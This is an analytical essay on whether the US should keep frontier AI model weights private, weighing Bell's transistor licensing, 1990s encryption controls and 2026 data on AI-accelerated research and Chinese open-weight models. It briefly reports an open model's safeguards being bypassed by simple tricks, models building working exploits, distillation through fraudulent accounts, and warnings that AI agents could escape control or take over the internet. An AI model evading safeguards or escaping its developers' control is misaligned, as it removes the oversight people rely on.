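A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Three physicists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, made the first one in 1947 as a small and reliable replacement for the vacuum tube. The transistor became a general-purpose technology, and AT&T deliberately shared it.

In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day course on making transistors for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Over 30 of them then bought licences to its transistor patents on standard terms, which included a $25,000 advance on future royalties. Bell also published the course material in books that engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook". Sharing the technology was in Bell's interest, because the American government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and high prices would have drawn attention to its power. Some Bell engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements.

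*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the patent, so citations are a rough measure of further invention. It compared 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field with as many citations before the course. From 1953, the transistor patents received about 135% more citations than the comparison group.

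Companies that had attended Bell's courses increased their citations far more, relative to their normal level, than companies that had not. Bell's teaching evidently helped, but these companies had either chosen to attend or been chosen by Bell, so they were probably keener on transistors to begin with. Many inventors also managed with only the patents and the cookbook. Few companies had attended the courses, and about two-thirds of the total increase came from those that had not.

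Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that an invention like the transistor has no good match for this comparison, and that they cannot tell whether the licences caused inventions that would never otherwise have happened or only brought them forward. They therefore also compared different users of the same patents. AT&T still dominated the telephone market and kept competitors out, so the licences should have made little difference to inventors of telephone equipment. As expected, the whole increase came from other fields.

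The antitrust case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, which was 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' citations of Bell patents rose by 17% as a result. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for larger and older companies. Citations of the transistor patents did not rise further when their royalties fell to zero, so the price mattered less once anyone could get a licence on known terms.

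Selling access to a closed model on standard terms is more like what Bell did in 1952 than what it did in 1956, and most of the benefit from the transistor came with the 1952 terms. But Bell's licensees could take the design away, change it and sell the result, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do.

#### What Japan gained

Watzinger and colleagues also looked at foreign companies and found no measurable effect from the 1956 decree. Foreigners could use the patents for free, but the decree required AT&T to supply technical information only to people living in the United States and free of foreign control. The comparison covers only patents from before 1949, so it leaves out the main transistor patents, which date from 1950 and 1951. It also cannot detect a company that made a successful product without patenting anything that cited Bell. The finding therefore doesn't show that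 a country can open its technology to everyone and keep most of the benefit.

Masaru Ibuka, a founder of the company that became Sony, heard about Bell's transistor licences on a trip to the United States. According to EEJournal, he failed to get a meeting with Bell and went home to seek help from Japan's trade ministry. Sony applied for a licence in 1953 and received it in 1954, but the licence did not give Sony a usable product. Early transistors could amplify sound in a hearing aid but struggled with radio frequencies, and AT&T's manufacturing arm would not share its method of growing crystals, as Hackaday's *How Sony Mastered The Transistor* (2024) recounts. Sony's first attempt, with a different type of transistor, failed.

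Sony began selling its own transistor in July 1954, six months after another Japanese company, Kobe Kogyo, and released its first transistor radio in August 1955. By the end of the decade Japan made more transistors than any other country, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Time's *Giant of the Midgets* attributes part of this success to many American companies concentrating on industrial and military uses while Ibuka went after ordinary consumers. Japan's trade barriers helped later. They were high enough that Motorola, which opened a sales office in Tokyo in 1962, soon saw it would not win much of the market that way, according to the National Academies' *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992).

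Historians have not settled how much American licensing contributed to Japan's rise. In 2024, a colleague of Richard John, a historian at Columbia University, asked a mailing list on his behalf for reliable work on how American antitrust policy had affected Japan's use of the transistor. Sugimoto (2024) pointed to two articles about Sony in reply. Japanese physicists had been discussing transistors since at least 1950, so Japan would have known about them even if Bell had refused to license them. But a refusal might have kept Japanese companies out of the American market, where Bell could have enforced its patents.

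Americans gained at least as much. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit and Bell's liberal licensing with starting the independent American chip industry and, through it, Silicon Valley. The economists Peter Grindley and David Teece thought AT&T's licensing policy might have created more wealth, at home and abroad, than the Marshall Plan. No one has calculated America's gain minus Japan's, and few Americans would have asked for that figure in the 1950s, because Japan was an ally and much poorer. Americans began to care about the difference in the 1980s. By then, according to Ding's figures, Japan was doing well at making electronics and badly at using them.

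AT&T lost little by licensing its patents. Its own inventors cited Bell patents slightly less after the decree, but citations elsewhere rose by more, and Bell Labs kept growing. AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose telephone customers paid for its research regardless. A company such as OpenAI, which has to pay for its next model partly by selling access to the current one, would risk much more by giving its models away.

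### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys make encryption stronger because they are harder to guess. The American government feared that strong encryption would stop its intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages, so it restricted exports, though companies could sell products of any strength at home. From late 1996, companies could export strong products that included "key recovery", which gave the authorities a way to obtain the key.

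The government's case was stronger than its critics acknowledged. The U.S. Department of Commerce conceded that a growing number of countries could produce sophisticated encryption, but noted that most of them were friendly to the United States and that a small group of leading companies supplied much of the world. Controls on those companies could therefore have a large effect. A 1996 joint study by the department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels indicated.

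The opposing evidence came mainly from a count of products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products rather than users, and a product that nobody buys does not hinder an intelligence agency. But 167 strong products show that a determined buyer could find a substitute.

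Such a buyer might never come back. The German company Brokat was able to enter the internet banking market because it could offer banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American web browsers provided. By 1998 it had half the European market and an American office. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of banking software because of a restriction on one small component.

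The controls also weakened security at home, though Americans were free to use any encryption they liked. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the export rules influenced what they sold to Americans. The government knew this and hoped the rules would also spread key recovery at home. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

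In 1996, a National Research Council committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and advised the government to relax the controls gradually without abolishing them. The government did so, and by October 2000 companies could export encryption products immediately to the European Union and eight other countries. No one can judge from public evidence whether the delay was worth it, because the main benefit was whatever American agencies managed to read in the meantime, which they don't publish. Encryption does only one job, but the controls harmed many kinds of business because almost every kind of online business needs it.

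### How far the cases apply to model weights

In all four cases the rival, or someone else the controls were meant to stop, ended up with the technology. This is weaker evidence against controls than it seems, because people write more about controls that failed in interesting ways than about secrets that were kept. The cases are better evidence of how much a delay matters. Two years mattered for the MiG-15 because a war followed. For a technology whose benefits arrive over decades, as the transistor's did, the same two years would matter less than how many companies at home could use the technology.

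Model weights could belong with either, since the same file might help an office manager write letters and a military hacker break into a network. Britain could have refused to sell a fighter engine without depriving its own hospitals of anything. But if the American government withholds weights because of the hacker, it also withholds them from American companies that want to run and adapt the model themselves.

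Model weights are easier to copy than machines and engines. Soviet engineers had to take the Nene apart, reproduce its materials and set up factories, and Sony had to work out for itself how to make a transistor fit for a radio. Britain and Bell kept some protection even after sharing because their staff held so much of the necessary knowledge and skill. A copied set of weights is identical to the original and works on the day it arrives, so a country that publishes its weights gets no similar protection while others learn to use them.

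However, copying a model gives a country less knowledge than copying an engine. Soviet factories learned to make good jet engines by rebuilding the Nene, and could then improve them. A Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model gets the product without most of the knowledge used to make it. Researchers have that knowledge, and they can change employers and countries, as Slater did. A government that withheld the weights but ignored the researchers would repeat the mistake Britain made between 1824 and 1843.

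Encryption software is the closest match, because it too is a file that anyone can copy perfectly. Programmers who published encryption code had to deal with U.S. export rules, which *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 2000) explains for open-source projects. But the mathematics was public, and a few good programmers abroad could write a strong product without American help. Nobody can produce a leading AI model that way, so the failure to contain encryption is a poor guide to how long a country could keep such a model to itself, although a rival that already has a comparable model would not need to wait for it.

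Encryption also runs on any computer, while a large model needs specialised chips every time someone uses it. Soviet factories could reproduce the Nene design that Britain handed over by the thousand, using their own materials. A Chinese company with American weights would still depend on chips that the United States can try to withhold.

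## The case for keeping the lead

A jet engine cannot design its successor, but the best AI models now do part of the research that produces the next ones. People who want American weights kept private think this makes a lead in AI worth more than a lead in engines or encryption ever was. Their argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI compounds, because better models speed up research on the next ones.
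2. A lead of a few months can become lasting military or economic power.
3. Publishing the weights of the best models shortens the lead.
4. What a country loses by not publishing is worth less than the lead it keeps.

If all four premises are true, a government should discourage its firms from publishing their best models. Premise 3 is true only if China gets a published model the same day and would otherwise have gone without an equally good one for some time. If China would have had one within weeks anyway, the argument fails, however fast AI research is going.

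### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, made the argument at book length in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that AI would match people at complex office work as soon as 2027. According to Lawfare, he wrote that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". He expected such AI to fit a century of discoveries into a decade, so a lead of even months could be overwhelming, according to AI Law Wiki's summary. He illustrated this with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with newer technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army.

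Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion built on the same thesis, so he has a financial stake in it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected governments to treat AI as a security matter, but the United States has since loosened some export controls.

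Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more cautious version of the argument in January 2025, after a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed people worldwide. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reprints passages in which he wrote that democracies would prevail only if their AI companies had better models than China's. He was writing about chips, though. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of them and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a while. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether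 the lead would last.

Amodei also thought that countries with equal AI might not be equally powerful. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his argument that China could direct more talent and money to military uses and also has a large industrial base.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now wants developers to slow down, though in a way that keeps the American lead. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

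Neither man wrote mainly about whether companies should publish weights. Someone could agree with Amodei about chips and still favour publishing American models, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and would benefit if the government discouraged open ones. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race Amodei wants to regulate.

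### Does a lead compound?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

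Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score is estimated to have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

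Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore have to take the strongest part of the case on trust. Anthropic sells access to its models to almost anyone who will pay but will not describe how it makes them, and the redactions suggest what it thinks a rival could use.

The public evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old speed, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

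Doubling the overall speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. For instance, if methods used to supply half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast: 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.

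Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, and tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra widens this to a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

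Cotra thinks this process could reinforce itself, since better models would speed up researchers even more, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under the same formula, a laboratory with a quarter of another's chips for experiments improves its methods only half as fast, even if both have the same model and equally fast researchers. A Chinese laboratory with an American model would have this problem as long as export controls kept it short of chips.

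OpenAI estimated from its own researchers' daily work that agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration*, November 2026). Agents' abilities are very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures.

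The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. One extrapolation from tests implied that the best models of September 2026 would complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents managed in real work, which was about 12 minutes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project read the evidence very differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they treat METR's result as a sign that automation is five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones.

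Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. An agent that fails at a fifth of its 12-minute jobs can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot. Naam's evidence counts more against full automation next year than against the doubling that METR measured. It also includes very little from Anthropic, whose models may be better at this work than OpenAI's.

#### Faster progress and a growing lead

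METR found that Anthropic is speeding up, but not that it is pulling away from China, which premise 1 requires. For a lead to compound, the leader has to speed up more than the follower.

Suppose the best models improve by one unit a month and a Chinese laboratory is three months behind, a gap of three units. If progress then doubles in speed everywhere and the laboratory stays three months behind, the gap grows to six units, which used to take six months of progress. (At 1.4 times the old speed, it would grow to what used to take 4.2 months.) The gap stays at six units as long as both sides keep the new speed. The gap in ability can therefore double while the lag in months stays the same.

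Now suppose that only the leader's speed doubles. The leader begins three units ahead, gains another unit each month, and is 15 units ahead after a year. The Chinese laboratory, at its old speed, would need 15 months to reach the point where the leader is then. If each better model also sped up work on the next, the gap would grow even faster.

Access to models helps determine which of these happens. Buyers of the transistor and the Nene had to work out for themselves how to improve them, but a model that can do AI research can help its new owner build a better one. This is the best reason to think that publishing weights harms the leader more now than it did in 2023. However, Chinese laboratories can already use Kimi K3.1 Pro for AI research, so an American release would help them only to the extent that the American model is better at it.

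The record so far gives premise 1 little support. Chinese laboratories have cut their lag from years, by Ding's 2023 estimate, to about three months. Most of that catching up happened before AI did much of the research, and the three-month figure covers only released models, so the true lead may be longer and may have started to grow. But an earlier acceleration did not give anyone a lasting lead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the speed of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Chinese companies soon published their own reasoning models.

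### From months to lasting power

Aschenbrenner's case for premise 2 relies on the speed of invention. If AI does a century of research in a decade, ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead in AI is worth five years of weapons research. British ministers thought Britain had about the same lead in jet engines in 1946.

But a country also has to build the weapons it designs and train people to use them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a lead in models should be decisive when manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances all affect who wins a war. Amodei's 2025 essay strengthens this objection by listing China's industrial base among the reasons China might come out ahead if both countries had equally good AI. If factories matter that much when the models are equal, they probably still matter when the American model is three months ahead.

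A short monopoly on a decisive weapon has not always led to lasting power, either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union later became its nuclear equal. Someone who believes in a compounding lead can fairly reply that an atomic bomb does not help to design the next one, but this reply makes premise 2 depend almost entirely on premise 1.

A lead of months would most plausibly matter in computer security, because attacking a network requires no factory. A government with the best model could find and repair flaws in its own systems before China had a model that could find them, or it could use the same ability against Chinese networks. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of uncontrolled agents could possibly take over the entire internet. If abilities change that quickly, half a year's warning is valuable.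 The advantage shrinks once China has a similar model, so this argument supports delaying publication more than it supports expecting lasting power.

Bauschard also sees a tension in Amodei's position, since AI strong enough to make industry and alliances irrelevant might escape the control of the country that built it, as Amodei himself fears. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a dangerous struggle more likely. Chinese officials can read these essays too, and one who accepts premise 2 has strong reason to spend more on AI, or to steal American weights before it is too late.

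#### Decades or months

If Ding is right that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, a three-month lead in 2026 will hardly affect which economy is larger in 2050. The evidence of acceleration does not refute this, since it comes from AI companies, where AI can spread unusually easily. Their staff are mostly programmers and researchers, who can often test within minutes whether code works. A furniture factory has neither advantage. METR could therefore be right about AI companies even if Ding is right about almost everyone else.

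People who expect superintelligence answer that firms took decades to adopt electricity because humans had to reorganise them, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do that work instead. Nobody can test this yet, but some observations would make one side's view more likely.

The case for a compounding lead would be stronger if Chinese laboratories trailed by a growing number of months, not only a growing gap in ability, while American progress kept accelerating. It would be stronger still if ordinary companies got large gains from each new model within weeks of its release, without changing much about how they work. Ding's view would be more plausible if the gains went mainly to firms that had spent years reorganising, or if research slowed again as laboratories ran short of chips and easy ideas. The simplest test would compare similar firms that use the newest model with firms that use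 one six months older. If the two groups do about equally well, a lead of a few months is worth little to the economy, though this test would not measure its military value.

### The money for the next model

Closed developers also have a commercial argument against free weights. They sell access to their models and spend the revenue on computing power to train better ones, which bring in more revenue. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and says that fierce competition from open models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to its users. A company that hosts someone else's published model only has to cover the cost of running it, while a closed developer must also recover the cost of training. If free weights push prices low enough, no developer can afford the next training run, and the country loses its lead.

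Some critics compare Chinese releases to dumping, which in trade policy means selling exports unfairly cheaply, often below cost. A steel company might do this until foreign mills close, then raise its prices. Giving weights away resembles dumping in that the developer recovers little of what it spent on them, although Moonshot does charge for some uses of K3. But Moonshot can never raise the price of K3's weights, because thousands of people may hold copies. It could exploit a competitor's ruin only by refusing to publish later models, and any hosting company could go on selling K3 in the meantime. The usual remedy for dumping is a tariff, which a government can't put on a download.

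Closed developers' revenue has so far grown quickly while good open-weight models have been freely available. By Todd's count, which leaves out Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November.

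The same filing gives some support to the revenue argument. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and it went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Moonshot published K3 in July, near the start of that quarter. But one quarter is too little evidence to tell whether K3 took customers from Anthropic, and the company mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

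Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can pay only if its sales keep growing very fast, and a modest fall in prices could make that much harder. The revenue argument could therefore be right about the next three years, even though it is a weak account of the past three.

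Withholding American weights does not remove the competition, because Chinese companies already give away models about three months behind the best closed ones. Secrecy therefore protects only the revenue from customers who will pay to be three months ahead. Judging by Anthropic's sales, they will pay a great deal, so a company in that position has good reason not to publish its current best model. But Amazon's Ergo is weaker than the Chinese models that anyone can download, so publishing it probably cost American closed developers very little.

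Competition can also encourage research. A developer whose customers will soon have a free alternative is under more pressure to keep improving than one with a protected market. New companies can build on published models without paying for a training run, just as start-ups built on Bell's patents after 1956. The American industry is already very competitive, and Karpf thinks Anthropic has been outcompeting OpenAI.

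But unlike AT&T, closed developers have no telephone monopoly to fund their research. Investors pay for a large training run only if they expect customers to pay for the result. The threat of a free model in three months may make a company work harder, but if its own model were free from the first day, customers would lose most of their reason to pay the company.

### Time for caution

A lead might also let a country be more careful. A developer who is far ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without losing first place, but one who is only just ahead may not risk the delay. Aschenbrenner called a healthy lead "decisive for safety" for this reason. In a 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how someone worried about a race could support export controls. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He was particularly worried about a race between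 evenly matched countries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed how openness would affect such a race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered what would be best for the world, not for one country, and distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people would benefit from the technology. He worried more about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI, when sharing code, science and perhaps information about capabilities could bring competitors so close together that no developer could win while using a safety measure that slowed it down or reduced performance. Sharing safety methods and goals seemed beneficial to him in both periods.

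Publishing weights would narrow the gap between competitors much as publishing code would, although weights are not one of Bostrom's categories. His analysis supports publishing the methods that make models safer even when a developer keeps the model, so it is not a case for secrecy in general. It also makes the case against publishing weights depend on how near very advanced AI is. Someone who believes Cotra's extrapolation rather than Naam will think the dangerous period has begun.

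The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. Amodei writes that an extra year or two, spent on making models do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A three-month lead is too short for that. In a second essay in November, he suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would use up the American lead in released models, unless Chinese laboratories also waited or a shortage of chips held them back. Keeping weights private can therefore be only part of a plan to gain time. Amodei's plan also includes outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

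An American company that slows down will also be overtaken by other American companies, sooner than by China. Withholding weights doesn't prevent this, so Amodei wants government support for limits that would apply to the whole industry.

Secrecy can also harm safety. Outside researchers can study a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights. Otherwise, they must use weaker models or whatever access a company allows. Embedded evaluators such as METR's would reduce this problem, but Anthropic's redactions show how much of what they learn may stay private.

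### What withholding costs

Premise 4 is easy to accept for anyone who accepts the first two. If a three-month lead could decide who dominates the century, keeping that lead easily outweighs slower adoption in a few thousand companies. Readers who don't believe a lead could matter that much would need estimates of both its benefits and the harm from slower adoption to judge premise 4.

Withholding the weights limits American firms less than it may seem, because they can still rent a closed model. They lose only the uses that an API doesn't allow, such as running the model on a hospital's own machines or changing it beyond what the developer permits. A firm that needs these uses can choose a model whose weights another developer has published, but the best of those are currently Chinese, which may worry the firm's government even if it suits the firm.

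The benefit of withholding a model also falls as the model ages, and it falls faster when progress is fast. In the worked example, a six-month-old model is six units behind the best one before the pace of progress doubles, and twelve units behind afterward. Publishing it then gives away much less of the leader's advantage, and it might still be good enough for most of the work in an insurance office. A government that accepts all four premises would therefore have little reason to stop a company from publishing last year's model.

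## Whether withholding weights delays China

Keeping a model private delays only those who cannot get an equally good one another way. British ministers estimated that refusing to sell the Nene jet engine would have delayed the Soviet Union by about two years. Withholding an American model would delay China substantially if China needed two years to match it, but would mainly inconvenience Americans if China needed only two weeks. Nobody has directly measured how long China would need, and the figures people usually quote measure something else.

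### China's other routes

Even if a developer withholds its weights, a Chinese laboratory can build a comparable model itself, and can shorten the work by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Spies or a disloyal employee can steal the weights. A Chinese company can also use the closed model without the weights by renting access through an intermediary, such as a reseller in a third country. Another developer may also publish a similar model. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, so anyone in China could download a model nearly as good as OpenAI's closed models.

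Withholding a model's weights stops Chinese companies from downloading it, but not from distilling it, renting access to it or stealing it. Distillation and renting require only the model's outputs, so a company that wants to stop them has to check who its customers are. Preventing theft requires good security, and if a company guards its computers badly, Chinese intelligence may obtain the weights even though they were never published.

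Commey counts a substitute for the American model as adequate if it does the particular job, and points out that a model may be good enough to find flaws in software without being able to carry out a whole intrusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test from October 2026 in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who wanted only such attacks would have little need for a better American model.

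### How far Chinese models trail

Raschka's figure of about three months comes from an index designed for comparing models over several years. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first closed model on public sale that scored as high and counts the days since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days before 3 December. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it, so the gap looks smallest just after a release.

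An average over several months avoids this problem. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates one for Epoch AI's general index of ability. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person.

The other main measurements concern cybersecurity, where governments worry most about a rival catching up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks, including one where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7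 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | Fitted to several | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
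| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ partly because the gap varies by skill. Epoch AI puts it at about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, for example. The gap also varies between tests within cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on the long simulated attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks to test on than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results probably underestimate them slightly.

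The measurements also used different Chinese models. AISI and Barry both tested models from Z.ai, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of four months, and published its weights in November, a lag of five.

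The difference between public and private tests is more worrying. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can get into training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Raschka's figure of three months is therefore probably too short for much real work. Four to seven months seems a better guess, and the lag may be longer for unusual tasks that no developer has prepared for.

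It's also hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, then 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and has since found that the gap has "broadly held". Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small errors in either rate would change that date a lot. If the American lead were compounding, one would expect the lag to grow. Of these figures, only Epoch AI's show that, and one extra month is weak evidence.

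### Why the lag is not the delay

All these figures measure how far open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lag behind closed American models sold to the public. Withholding weights delays China by the time between the day it could have downloaded an American model and the day it gets an adequate substitute by any route. This delay can be shorter or longer than the lag.

The delay is shorter, and may be zero, for a Chinese company that rents the American model through a reseller. It is also shorter for Moonshot, which can use its own models before anyone else can download the weights. Withholding this year's American model causes no delay for a job that last year's Chinese model already does well.

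Where test scores overstate a Chinese model's ability, withholding weights delays China by longer than the lag in scores. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". A user who needs that extra capability has to wait for the next Chinese model or the one after.

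The American lead is longer than the lag between released models because American companies also have models they haven't released. Publishing weights would have little effect on this extra lead, since a company that published every model's weights on its release date would still keep the model to itself until then.

One recent case comes closer to measuring a delay. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai had published a model that was also good at building such attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. In May, Amodei had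 said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Five months was evidently long enough for defenders to do something useful. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if people think a free competitor is dangerous. They describe both models as strong but don't show that they are equal, and Barry's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker. Anthropic also didn't let most American companies rent the model, so the case can't show how much of the five months came from keeping the weights private and how much from refusing to sell access.

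If a government withholds every new model, China is always about five months behind. That matters much more than getting a single model five months late, especially to someone who thinks AI is speeding up its own development.

### The distillation dispute

The lag also depends on what American companies sell. If Chinese laboratories catch up partly by training on the outputs of American models, they would be further behind without those outputs.

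In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily produce, so such accounts could escape notice. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objected to the false accounts and to companies in a region it doesn't serve using its model to build competing ones. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

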